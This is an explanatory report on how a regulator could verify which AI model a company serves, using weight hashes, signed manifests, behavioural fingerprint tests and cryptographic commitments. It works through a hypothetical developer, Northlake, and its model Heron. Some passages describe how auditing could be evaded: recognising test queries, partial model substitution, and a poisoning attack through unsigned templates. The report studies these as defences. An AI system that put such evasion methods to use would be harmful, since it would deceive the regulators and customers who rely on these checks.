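A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most common, always produces 32 bytes, which engineers write as 64 letters and digits, whether the file is a one-line email or 800 GB of weights. If Northlake gave the Lyon firm a SHA-256 hash for each version of Heron, the firm would receive 64 characters per version. Identical files give identical values on any computer, and changing a single bit gives a completely different value.

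Two further properties make the value useful as evidence. *Second-preimage resistance* means that someone who has Heron 3 can't feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. This protects customers against an outsider who alters the weights and passes them off as the registered model. *Collision resistance* means that nobody can feasibly find two different files that share a hash, even when free to design both. Without it, Northlake could deceive the regulator by preparing a harmless Heron and a dangerous one with the same hash, registering that hash and switching between them later.

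Collisions are much easier to find than second preimages. Similarly, a room of 23 people probably contains two who share a birthday, but probably nobody who shares yours. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* uses the estimate that someone trying files at random should expect the first collision after about 1.25 × √N attempts, where N is the number of possible hashes. For a 64-bit hash that is about 5.4 billion, which a graphics card could try in minutes. For SHA-256 it is about 4 × 10^38, which is infeasible. Engineers often shorten hashes to make them readable, but a 16-character version has only 64 bits, so a registry form needs room for all 64 characters of a SHA-256 hash.

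### Hashing a model of 800 gigabytes

Suppose Heron 3 has 400 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, for a total of 800 GB. Northlake would split the weights across many files and ship them with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which breaks text into the units the model processes. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous step, so computing one hash over the whole model would use only one processor, even if others were available.

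Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, recommends one hash for a small model, one per file for a larger model, and one per portion of a file for the very largest. Northlake could then combine the portions in a Merkle tree:

1. It puts the files in a fixed order, such as alphabetical by name, and cuts them into 800 chunks of 1 GB.
2. It hashes each chunk. These 800 hashes are the leaves of the tree.
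3. It joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 400. If a level has an odd number, it adds a padding value.
4. It repeats the third step until one hash, the root, remains. The levels have 400, 200, 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 hashes.

The root depends on every bit of the model. To prove that one chunk belongs to Heron 3, Northlake supplies the chunk and the ten hashes needed to compute the root from it, which total 320 bytes. An inspector hashes the chunk, combines the result with each of the ten hashes in turn and compares the final value with the registered root. Spot checks therefore require little data or computation. If Northlake had altered a tenth of the chunks, an inspector who tested 30 at random would have about a 4% chance of missing the change.

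For 800 leaves the tree is a convenience, because a plain list of all the hashes would be only 26 KB. The tree matters more when the pieces are small. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses blocks of 8,192 bytes, which would give Heron 3 about 98 million leaves and a list of 3 GB. A proof for one block would still need only 27 hashes.

### How long it takes

Published timings come from much smaller models than Heron 3, so the last column below assumes that speed doesn't change with model size. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, ran each of its tests once, on an early version of its tool.

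| Test | Model size | Time | 800 GB at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors, 1 GB pieces in parallel | 14 GB | 1.8 seconds | Under 2 minutes |
| Gan and Ghodsi, CPU, slowest hash function | 8.6 GB | 26 seconds | About 40 minutes |
| Sigstore, 2 virtual processors | 14 GB | About 2 minutes | About 2 hours |

The first row is optimistic because it requires storage that delivers almost 8 GB a second. The second row agrees with *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), which puts the time for a SHA-256 check of a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor at several minutes.

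Gan and Ghodsi also hashed models on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Their fastest method was 11 to 269 times quicker than hashing on a CPU. The gain was smallest for SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Four types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical hashes, which matters if an official has to recompute a hash on different hardware.

Even two hours is very little time for a company that has just trained a frontier model, so hashing time is no obstacle to registering every version.

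### Signed manifests

A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not who vouches for them. To vouch for its model's files, Northlake would list them and their hashes in a manifest and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that the manifest came from Northlake and that nobody had edited it.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main format for signing a manifest, which is a list of the hashes of a model's files. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is an industry body. The manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature sits in a separate file, so the developer doesn't have to repackage the model. To verify a model, the software checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the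 manifest.

A company can sign with its own long-lived key, but anyone who steals the key can sign too. With Sigstore, the developer instead logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft and gets a certificate that expires soon afterwards. The tool records each signing in a public log that accepts additions but no changes, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Such a log would give a registry a date that Northlake could not revise. Northlake could also watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make. To keep an unreleased Heron out of public view, Northlake could run a private copy of the system.

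Nobody appears to have counted how many models carry signatures, but several large publishers use the format. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face, and OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) lists IBM as another adopter. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, says in the OpenSSF podcast *Signing the Future* (2026) that the upload software for Kaggle, a platform for sharing models and data, signs models automatically. Version 1.1.1 of the signing tool is labeled "alpha", and OpenSSF still lists the project in its "sandbox", the stage for new projects.

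A signature identifies the signer, who may not be the developer. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the signature shows that the file came from NVIDIA. If a cloud company signed a copy of Heron, a regulator would still need Northlake's own hash to know whether the cloud company had changed it.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. Software companies use these lists to find which programs contain a faulty component. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models, datasets and licenses. The two main standards, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI, but *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that adoption remains limited. It cites a survey in which only about half the respondents were familiar with software bills of materials.

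Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, measured how much of such a list could be filled in from public information. They used an automatic tool to generate a bill of materials for each of the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads, out of 2.9 million. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Every list had a name and a version. About 73% included a license, 39% a dataset and 10% a safety-risk assessment, but only 211 lists had a description beyond placeholder text. Some of these gaps may come from the tool rather than the developers, since several fields were empty for every model.

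None of the fields they counted is a hash of the weights. A bill of materials for the bank's mortgage assistant could therefore score well and still not show which Heron the bank started from. The standard would be more useful to a registry if each component came with its root hash. Maruseac says the next version of OpenSSF's format should be able to record that one model came from quantizing another. His group has proposed putting each such statement on its own line of a single file, but he points out that someone could then delete a line. A bank could hide its model's parent by deleting the line that records it, unless a registry already held a copy.

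### Changes that break the match, and changes that don't

Much routine engineering alters a model's files without altering its answers much:

- *Conversion.* Different programs expect weights in different file formats. Rewriting Heron 3 in another format can keep every number and still rearrange the bytes.
- *Splitting.* A model of 800 GB doesn't fit on one GPU, so Northlake divides the weights among many. The pieces together hold the same numbers, but none of them has a hash in the registry.
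- *Quantization.* At one byte per parameter Heron 3 shrinks to 400 GB. It has 400 chunks, none of which match.

Adapters are a harder case. An adapter is a small file of extra weights, produced by fine-tuning, that software adds to the original weights. If the bank keeps its mortgage adapter in a separate file, the 800 GB of original weights still match Heron 3 exactly, so an inspector who checked only those weights would miss the change in the assistant's answers. If the bank merges the adapter into the weights, they no longer match, although the assistant answers almost exactly as it did with the separate file.

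Changing the system instructions, filters, tools or sampling settings does not change the weights or their hash. Sampling settings control how the software chooses each word from the probabilities that the model assigns. Raising one of them, called temperature, makes the software pick unlikely words more often, so the hospital's Heron might give a dose that it would almost never give at the tested setting.

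Templates, the standard text that software wraps around each question before the model receives it, are a particular weakness. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works because many publishers sign the weights but not the templates or configuration files. Signing the complete release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack. According to the paper, publishers of open models rarely do this because they treat templates as code that people are free to edit.

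If one hash covered the whole release, a registry could not tell from the hash whether a developer had corrected a typing error in a template or released a new model. Northlake could register two root hashes, one for the weights and one for the complete release. If only the second changed, an official would know that the weights were the ones the testers saw and that other files had changed.

### Registering variants and recipes

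Northlake could avoid some mismatches by hashing the weight values instead of the files. It would sort the model's arrays of weights by name, write each in an agreed number format and hash each array separately. Conversion and splitting would then not change the hashes, as long as the inspector could reassemble any divided arrays. Version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's tool can hash only files and portions of files, although its documentation mentions arrays as a possible unit.

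Gan and Ghodsi do something similar by hashing each layer of a model, which they suggest for auditing fine-tuning that changes only some layers. If the bank had trained only the last few layers of Heron 3, the hashes of the other layers would still match Northlake's. An official could then identify the parent even if the bank had not declared it, although quantizing the model would hide the connection.

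For quantized and merged models, Northlake could register each variant it serves, with its own root and the recipe that produced it. The recipe would list the parent's root, the software and its version, the settings, and the hashes of any other files used, such as an adapter. If Northlake served Heron 3 at full precision, at one byte per parameter, and at one byte with a medical adapter merged in, it would file three roots and two recipes. An inspector with the full-precision file could follow each recipe and check whether the result had the registered root. This check works for rounding and merging, which are plain arithmetic, if the recipe specifies every detail. It usually fails for training, because large runs spread over many GPUs seldom produce exactly the same weights twice, so a recipe for a fine-tuned Heron would describe its origin without letting anyone confirm it.

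The Coalition for Secure AI asks for a new signature after every alteration, including fine-tuning, distillation and quantization. A registry could reasonably ask for less. The start-up that quantized Heron 3 could file one recipe and one root, and every copy it sold would match. When an altered model has no recipe, an inspector has to compare the answers statistically instead.

### What a match establishes

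A matching root shows that the inspected file is bit-for-bit identical to the one Northlake hashed for the registry, but not that Northlake is using that file. Northlake could keep the March version of Heron on a disk for inspectors while using another version to answer the hospital's questions. The hospital can't check, because it only sends questions to Northlake's servers and has no file to hash.

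Even when the operator is honest, the weights file can change between the hash check and the moment the software loads it. Gan and Ghodsi avoid this problem by hashing the weights after they are loaded into GPU memory. But they assume that whoever runs the check is trustworthy, and an inspector can't assume that of a company under investigation. To show that a running service uses the weights with a given hash, the inspector needs evidence from the hardware.

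Northlake may also have hashed the wrong file. An engineer could pick an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) by mistake, or the company could deliberately register a safer model than the one it sells. Someone could also have tampered with the model before anyone signed it. Google (2025) says that signing lets users trust a model, assuming nobody has compromised the system that trained it, but Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, so that comparing the two would expose changes made in between. A correct hash would still not show whether the model is safe.

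The hash is still strong evidence in a dispute. Suppose a court orders Northlake to hand over the weights behind the hospital's wrong dose. If Northlake registered a root for each version when it deployed it, it can't substitute a corrected file, because that file's root would not match the registered one. The court would still need logs to show which of the three versions was running that day.

### Repeating the calculation years later

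A court might ask for the file five years after the event, and the software may have changed by then. Some early users of the OpenSSF format had this problem within months. They had adopted one of several trial formats, and version 1.0 of the tool, released in April 2025, settled on a single format that was incompatible with some of the earlier ones. The tool has since added a second hash function, BLAKE3, which gives a different value from SHA-256 for the same file.

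A regulator would need at least these fields:

| Field | Entry for Heron 3 | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function | SHA-256, all 32 bytes | An official may use another function and get another value |
| Chunk size | 1,000,000,000 bytes | Some software counts 1 GB as 1,073,741,824 bytes, which gives 746 chunks and a different root |
| Tree rules | How to join pairs and pad odd levels | Heron's tree has odd levels at 25, 13 and 7, and each needs the same padding |
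| Files | Path, order, length and hash of each | A missing or renamed file changes the root, and nobody can tell why |
| Exclusions | Files left out, such as training logs | An official may hash too much, since Sigstore's tool skips some files automatically |
| Number format | Type, byte order and array names | Nobody can repeat a conversion or a recipe |
| Software | Name and version of the tool and format | The official has to guess which rules applied |
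| Signature | Signature, certificate and log entry | A short-lived certificate will have expired, so only the log shows that it was valid at the time |
| Origin | Parent's root and recipe, if any | A variant has no link to the model that testers examined |
| Root | All 64 characters | There is nothing to compare |

The registry could also publish a small sample file with its correct root. An official who had to rewrite the software could test it on the sample before trusting a mismatch on Heron. Filing a second root, made with a different hash function, would protect old entries if someone found a weakness in the first function.

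The entry is useful only if somebody still has the weights, since an 800 GB file can't be rebuilt from its 32-byte hash. The law would have to require Northlake to keep every registered version for a fixed period. Storing one version of Heron costs roughly $200 a year at ordinary cloud prices.

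## Behavioural fingerprints of deployed models

The hospital receives only text from the model, so it has no weight file to hash. Nobody can reconstruct 800 GB of weights from a few sentences.

Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because a model picks its words partly at random. Answers can differ even without this randomness. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues set two open models to always pick the most likely word, then compared answers from commercial services with answers from copies on their own computers. Across 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly. The researchers suspect small irregularities in how graphics chips calculate and differences between the services' software.

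Outsiders therefore have to use a statistical test. They check whether the service's answers differ from the registered model's answers more than the registered model's answers differ from each other. The profile of answers they compare is called a behavioural fingerprint.

### One test in full

Much of the later work measures itself against a test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The models they studied are now obsolete, but the procedure isn't:

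1. The auditor fixes a set of prompts, a maximum answer length and settings such as temperature.
2. The auditor puts each prompt several times to a reference, which is a copy of the model that the auditor trusts.
3. The auditor does the same with the service under test.
4. The auditor calculates a distance between the two collections of answers.
5. The auditor works out how large a distance chance alone would produce, and compares.

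The distance is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a score, k, for how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which the two answers have the same token, and score answers to different prompts as zero. Let a and a′ be two different answers from the reference, b and b′ two different answers from the service, and N the number of answers from each. The sums run over all such pairs, counted in both orders when both answers come from the same source:

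MMD = [Σ k(a, a′) + Σ k(b, b′)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ k(a, b) / N²

The first part measures how similar each source's answers are to one another, and the second measures how similar they are to the other source's answers. If the same model produced all the answers, the two parts nearly cancel.

Suppose an inspector uses one prompt, asking Heron to name a blood thinner in one word, and collects ten answers each from the reference and the service. The reference gives "warfarin" seven times and "heparin" three times. The service gives "warfarin" four times and "heparin" six times. With one-word answers, k is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Matches make up 48 of the 90 ordered pairs within the reference, 42 of the 90 within the service, and 46 of the 100 pairs across the two. The distance is 48/90 + 42/90 − 2 × 46/100, or 0.08.

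To judge whether 0.08 is large, the inspector splits the 20 answers at random into two groups of ten, recalculates the distance, and repeats this thousands of times. About 37% of these random splits produce a distance of at least 0.08. This share, the p-value, is far too high to suggest a different model. With the same proportions in 100 answers from each side, fewer than 1 split in 10,000 would produce so large a distance.

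In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and about ten answers per prompt. They set the threshold so that 5% of honest services would fail. The test's median power, the share of altered models it detected, was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a hidden statistical watermark. It was much weaker at detecting a reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, which most engineers regard as harmless. Fine-tuning a model on computer code changed its Wikipedia continuations enough that the test detected it more than half the time after a single pass through the new data.

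Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one provider's address for one model, in the summer of 2024. The endpoints belonged to nine companies offering four of Meta's Llama models. Gao and colleagues accepted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's weights as a reference, and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both at the 1% significance level in at least half of ten repeats. Eleven of the 31 endpoints (35%) failed. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that would alter the answers. Each audit cost less than $1.

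A failure can have a trivial cause, however. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the MMD test to a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, and the service failed every time. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which spoiled the position-by-position comparison. Restoring the space reduced the failure rate to 21%.

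### Cheaper tests, and tests for silent changes

Zhu and colleagues' own test needs the service to answer each of 100 ordinary user questions only once. For each question, the auditor also generates 100 answers on a trusted local copy, scores every answer by how predictable its words were to that copy, and notes where the service's answer ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly. The test usually outperformed MMD, but both mostly missed 8-bit quantization in two of the three models. The test requires the reference model's weights, so a regulator could use it on Heron only if Northlake handed them over.

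*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tests a model's identity using its biases when asked to choose at random. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47, Llama 3.3 favored 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Bruckner put ten such requests, in four languages, to 165 models and spent $34.44 on about 326,000 answers. With all 40 combinations of request and language, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With 16 combinations and 240 one-word answers, both error rates were 9.5%.

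In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list. They collected 50 answers per prompt and compared the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt, using a chi-squared test, which measures how far counts differ from those expected. They then combined the five results so that a large difference on one prompt could decide the outcome. For the four models they examined most closely, over 99.5% of decisions were correct. Because that average includes 15 substitutes for every honest service, the test could still wrongly flag 5% of honest services.

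Other tests detect only whether a service has changed over time. They can be far more sensitive, because the service's earlier answers are the reference. Some services return the probability of each candidate word along with the answer, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used these probabilities to detect a single step of fine-tuning. They send the letter "x", request one token, average the logarithm of each candidate's probability over many requests, and compare the averages between two periods. They tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Adapters trained for a few steps were harder to detect, because they change the model much less. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned probabilities.

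*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without access to output probabilities. It uses prompts for which two words are tied as the most likely output. At minimum temperature, the service returns sometimes one word and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one word appears. With three samples per prompt, an unchanged model still gives the same word every time in one case out of four, so the method averages over five prompts. In a 23-day test on 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

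| Method | What the auditor needs | Answers per check | Reported performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text distance, Gao and colleagues | A trusted copy to sample | About 250 | Median power 77% with 5% false alarms | Under $1 |
| Ranking, Zhu and colleagues | The reference model's weights | 100 | Detects many 4-bit versions, few 8-bit ones | Not reported |
| Short choices, Miao and colleagues | 5,000 stored answers | 250 | Over 99.5% correct on four models | $0.003 to $0.048 |
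| One-word answers, Bruckner | A trusted copy to sample | 240 | 9.5% error in each direction | At most a few cents |
| Word probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues | A service that returns probabilities | One an hour | Detects one step of fine-tuning | $0.14 a year |
| Tied words, Chauvin and colleagues | Earlier answers from the same service | 15 | Scores a changed model above an unchanged one 90% of the time | $2.20 a year, if hourly |

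Most of the cheap tests look only at a model's first word, which is a problem for models that reason at length before they answer. Bruckner excluded models that don't allow hidden reasoning to be switched off, and Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off or down wherever they could. If the hospital uses Heron with reasoning switched on, a fingerprint taken with it off may not match the behaviour the nurses see.

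### What a failure or a pass establishes

A failed test shows that a model's behavior differs from the reference, but not why. *KBF* (2026), which describes another auditing method, defines a rejection as inconsistency with the reference under the tested conditions. Changing those conditions can cause failures even when the weights stay the same. Miao and colleagues changed only the configuration, for instance by adding a bland system instruction or asking for answers in a particular format, and some models failed often even after minor changes. GPT-6 Sol failed every time after larger changes.

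The supplier's instructions could therefore make the hospital's assistant fail the fingerprint test even if it ran exactly the registered Heron. An inspector should first test Northlake's API with the registered settings. To test the assistant itself, the inspector would need a reference made with the supplier's instructions in place.

The same weights can also produce different answers when hosted by another provider. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, and in ten pairs the answers differed more than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those providers may have altered the model, but different software could also explain the differences.

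*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, warns that passing a fingerprint test does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the answers the auditor sampled. The problem is worse if a service can recognize test queries, since it could answer those with the registered model and all others with a different one. A pass would then show only that the auditor had received the right model, though a failure would still count against the service, because its answers differed from the registered model's.

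Partial substitution is also hard to detect. Cai and colleagues found that when only a minority of answers came from a quantized copy, the MMD test flagged substitution no more often than its false alarm rate. Northlake could innocently produce a similar mixture by sending short questions to a smaller Heron. Miao and colleagues can estimate each model's share of the answers if the shares stay constant and the auditor has fingerprints of both models. In their simulations, with 50 answers per prompt and an even split between two models, the typical error was about six percentage points. They have not yet tried this on a live service.

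### A thousand tests a week

If a regulator ran a test for detecting model changes on 1,000 services every week, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms a week, or 520 a year. If five of the services really had changed in a given week and the test caught four of them, about ten of the 14 alarms would be false. An alarm from such a test should not be enough on its own to suspend a model.

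To keep the chance of any false alarm across 1,000 weekly tests below 5%, the regulator could use a stricter threshold, dividing 5% by 1,000 and acting only on p-values below 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. Gao and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment, called a Bonferroni correction, for endpoints they tested on three sets of prompts. With the stricter threshold, the auditor would miss more real changes unless it collected more answers. Some methods, as published, also can't produce p-values that small. A test that uses 1,000 shuffles can't measure a p-value much below 1 in 1,000, and Miao and colleagues' procedure never returns a combined value below 1 in 10,000.

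Repeating the test is probably more practical. The regulator could test all 1,000 services at the 1% level, collect fresh answers from the dozen or so that fail, and test those again. About one false alarm would remain every ten weeks after the second round, and about one every 19 years after a third. However, a service that had really changed would also have to fail all three rounds to be flagged. If each round caught 80% of real changes, three rounds would catch only 51%, so the later rounds should use many more answers, which is feasible because they cover so few services.

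This arithmetic assumes that false alarms come from chance. A missing space or an unusual chip would cause a failure in every round, so somebody has to ask the provider what happened. When Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers in their tracking study about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The study also needed a strict threshold. Its hourly checks amounted to roughly 375,000 comparisons, of which a 1% threshold would have flagged about 3,750 by chance, so the researchers reported a change only if the distance rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum.

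A regulator would need the power to require a provider to hand over its deployment log, the settings in use and the hash of the weights after three failed fingerprint checks. The failed checks would justify the request, but the regulator should take action against the service only on the evidence in those records.

### Recognizing a derivative by its behavior

To find out whether the start-up's model was derived from Heron 3, an inspector needs traits that survive quantization and fine-tuning. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the inspector gives both models the same prompts and counts how often their outputs match. Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the inspector also compares the start-up's model with several of them. If Heron 3 matches it significantly more often than any of the unrelated models does, the start-up's model was probably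 derived from Heron 3.

Other methods look for more durable traits. *Stemma* (2026) borrows an idea from software that sorts inputs into fixed categories, where a derived model tends to draw the boundaries between categories in the same places as its parent. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses patterns in how models refuse requests and tests the method on 76 derivatives. The fingerprint survived quantization, fine-tuning, adapters and merging, but it was vulnerable to attacks that strip out a model's safety training, which produce the derivatives a regulator would most want to trace.

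Lineage tests can misidentify a model's family. Bruckner's test, which uses one-word answers, placed a model in its documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. It correctly placed a model built on DeepSeek V3 closest to three DeepSeek models, but it placed a Llama derivative that NVIDIA had trained heavily closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was about as close to an open Qwen model as two samples of one model usually are to each other. Bruckner calls this a statistical deviation and does not allege fraud.

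If the start-up hands over its files, an inspector can also examine the model's internal calculations. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares fingerprints of this kind. Two weight-based fingerprints became noticeably less similar to the parent's after some fine-tuning, while one called TrFP stayed close to a perfect match in every fine-tuned model.

Northlake could also plant a fingerprint in Heron before release, such as an unusual response to a secret cue. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports experiments in which planted fingerprints remained effective after quantization and most survived fine-tuning on two outside datasets. A planted fingerprint would help Northlake prove that the start-up had copied its model. A regulator would have to rely on Northlake for the cue, and models released without a fingerprint could not be identified this way.

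Even a strong behavioral resemblance may not show how two models are related. A model distilled from Heron's answers could behave like Heron in many ways without containing any of its weights. The inspector should treat the resemblance as a reason to ask the start-up for its files and the recipe that produced them.

### Hashes and fingerprints compared

| | Weight hash | Behavioral fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
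| Who can run the check | Anyone who holds the weight file | Anyone who can query the service and has a trusted reference |
| What counts as a match | Every bit is the same | The answers differ no more than chance would explain |
| Harmless changes | Converting or splitting the files breaks the match | Converting the files should make little difference, but new instructions or settings can break the match |
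| Strength as evidence | Near certainty about the file, none about what the service runs | A probability about the answers sampled, with errors in both directions |
| Lifespan | As long as the file and the hashing rules survive | Until the provider updates the model, unless someone has kept a reference |

A hash can identify the file in Northlake's archive, and a fingerprint gives some evidence about whether the hospital is using the model in that file, but only evidence from the hardware would settle this.

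If Northlake quantizes Heron 3 to 8 bits, the hash no longer matches, but most behavioural fingerprint tests will probably still identify the model as Heron 3. A regulator that wants to know about every change should use hashes or the sensitive tests for silent changes. Neither hashes nor fingerprints are enough to show whether last spring's safety results still apply, so somebody should repeat some of the safety tests.

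### What an entry has to keep

Nobody can fingerprint a model version that is no longer available, so a registry entry should include reference samples collected from each version while it was in service, along with the prompts, settings and dates.

Miao and colleagues spent between $0.06 and $0.96 on a reference of 5,000 answers. Even at the higher price, sampling the three Herons in use before the hospital's complaint would have cost less than $3. The registry or an independent tester should collect the samples through the same API that customers use, because Northlake could otherwise send answers from a different version. The registry should keep the prompts in the confidential part of the entry, because publishing them would make a test easier to recognize.

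Some references don't work for a model's next version. Chauvin and colleagues found that prompts that produce a tie between one model's top words are almost no more likely than other prompts to produce a tie in a different model. A registry that used ties would therefore have to search for new prompts whenever Northlake released a substantially different Heron. Bruckner warns that references need updating when models change, but has not measured how fingerprints drift over many months.

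Stored samples also cover only the prompts that someone chose to run. After the complaint, the inspector would want to put the hospital's dosing question to the version in use that day, perhaps 500 times, to see how often it gave ten times the right dose. To make this possible, Northlake would have to keep the serving software along with the archived weights, so that an inspector could run the old version again.

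A restarted model might run on newer chips and answer slightly differently from the original. To check the restarted Heron, the inspector would give it the original prompts and compare its answers with the samples the registry collected in the spring. If they matched, the inspector could go on to the dosing question with some confidence that the answers came from the right model.

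## Public commitments paired with confidential disclosures

The registry has to hide its fingerprinting prompts from Northlake, and Northlake wants to keep most of its own filing secret too. It won't publish Heron's weights or training details, because competitors could copy them. But the hospital and its lawyers worry that if only Northlake and a few officials can read the file, someone could rewrite it after the patient came to harm without outsiders ever knowing.

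Northlake can largely satisfy both sides by publishing a commitment, a short value computed from the confidential file. The value doesn't reveal the file, but an auditor who later receives the file can recompute the value to check whether the file has changed.

### How a commitment works

To commit to a message m, Northlake picks a random value r, puts it in front of m and hashes the two together:

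C = H(r || m)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two strings end to end. Northlake publishes C and keeps r and m private. To open the commitment, it reveals r and m, and anyone can then hash them and compare the result with C.

A commitment is *binding* if Northlake can't find a different r and m that give the same C. With SHA-256, doing so would require finding a collision, which is infeasible. The commitment is *hiding* if outsiders can't learn anything about m from C. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026), which applies commitments to model weights, relies on both properties. Binding stops a company from changing the weights after publishing C, and hiding keeps the verifier from learning them.

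Short or predictable messages need the random value. Suppose Northlake committed to Heron's parameter count with a bare hash. Providers report the count to two significant figures on the EU's form, which leaves only 270 possible answers between 10 billion and 10 trillion. A rival could hash all 270 on a laptop to find the match. Committing to the exact count would be little safer, because a rival who guessed that Heron had between 300 and 500 billion parameters could try all 200 billion candidates on a graphics card the same day. With r in front, the rival would also have to guess r, whose 32 random bytes have about 10^77 possible values.

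The length of r has to be fixed. Otherwise Northlake could commit to 1400 billion parameters and later claim that the 1 was the last digit of r and that m was 400.

The weights don't need a random value, because nobody can guess 800 GB of data. If one were added, a cloud company that ran Heron for Northlake would have to ask Northlake for r before it could check its copy against the registry. A bare hash does let a thief confirm that a stolen copy is genuine, but that drawback seems small compared with the benefit of letting every honest holder check the file.

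### Building a two-part entry

Northlake and the registry could build an entry for Heron 3 like this:

1. Northlake lists the confidential fields, say 16 of them, including the exact parameter count, the training record and a report on each group of tests.
2. For each field it draws a fresh r and hashes the field's name, r and the contents together.
3. It joins the 16 results in a Merkle tree, as it did with the chunks of the weight file, and gets one root for the whole record.
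4. It sends the registry the weight hash, the record root and, over a secure channel, every field with its random value.
5. An official recomputes the record root from the fields. If it matches, the registry assigns an entry number and a date, and signs the public part.

| Item | Public part | Confidential part |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Entry number, developer, version name | Nothing more |
| Date | The day the registry accepted the entry | Dates of training and testing |
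| Weights | Root hash | Nothing, because the weights stay with Northlake |
| Other fields | One root covering all 16 | The contents of each field, with its r |
| Status | In service or withdrawn | The reasons for any change |

The official's check matters because a commitment doesn't reveal what was committed to. Without the check, Northlake could commit to a blank page, and nobody would find out until a court asked for the report.

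### Showing one field to one auditor

Suppose a group of hospitals hires an auditor to read the March report on Heron's medical answers. Northlake gives the auditor the report, its r and four hashes, 128 bytes in total, that stand for the other 15 fields. The auditor uses them to recompute the record root, just as an inspector does with a chunk of the weight file, and compares the result with the public entry. The training record and the other test reports stay private.

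One of those four hashes is the commitment to a neighboring field. If that field were the parameter count and had no r of its own, the auditor could recover the count by guessing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses a similar tree, with a random value in every leaf, to record a model's calculations. Each leaf also includes the item's position, so nobody can present one item as another. Northlake's record uses the field name for the same purpose, so the check would fail if Northlake presented its report on coding tests as the medical one.

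Opening a commitment reveals the whole field, so one field can't give different readers different levels of detail. The EU's form, for example, gives officials a more exact parameter count than it gives customers. To do the same, Northlake would have to file the count as two fields, one for each group, and the registry would have to check that they were consistent.

Anyone who obtains an opening can also verify it, even if they were never supposed to see it. If the auditor passed the March report to a newspaper along with its r and the four hashes, the newspaper could verify that the report was genuine, whereas Northlake could dispute an ordinary leaked document. The cryptography doesn't stop the auditor from sharing the report, so the auditor's contract or a law has to require confidentiality.

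### A log that keeps old entries visible

Binding prevents Northlake from swapping the file behind a published value, but someone could still replace the value itself. An official who wanted to help Northlake might replace Heron's March root with a new one and keep the old date.

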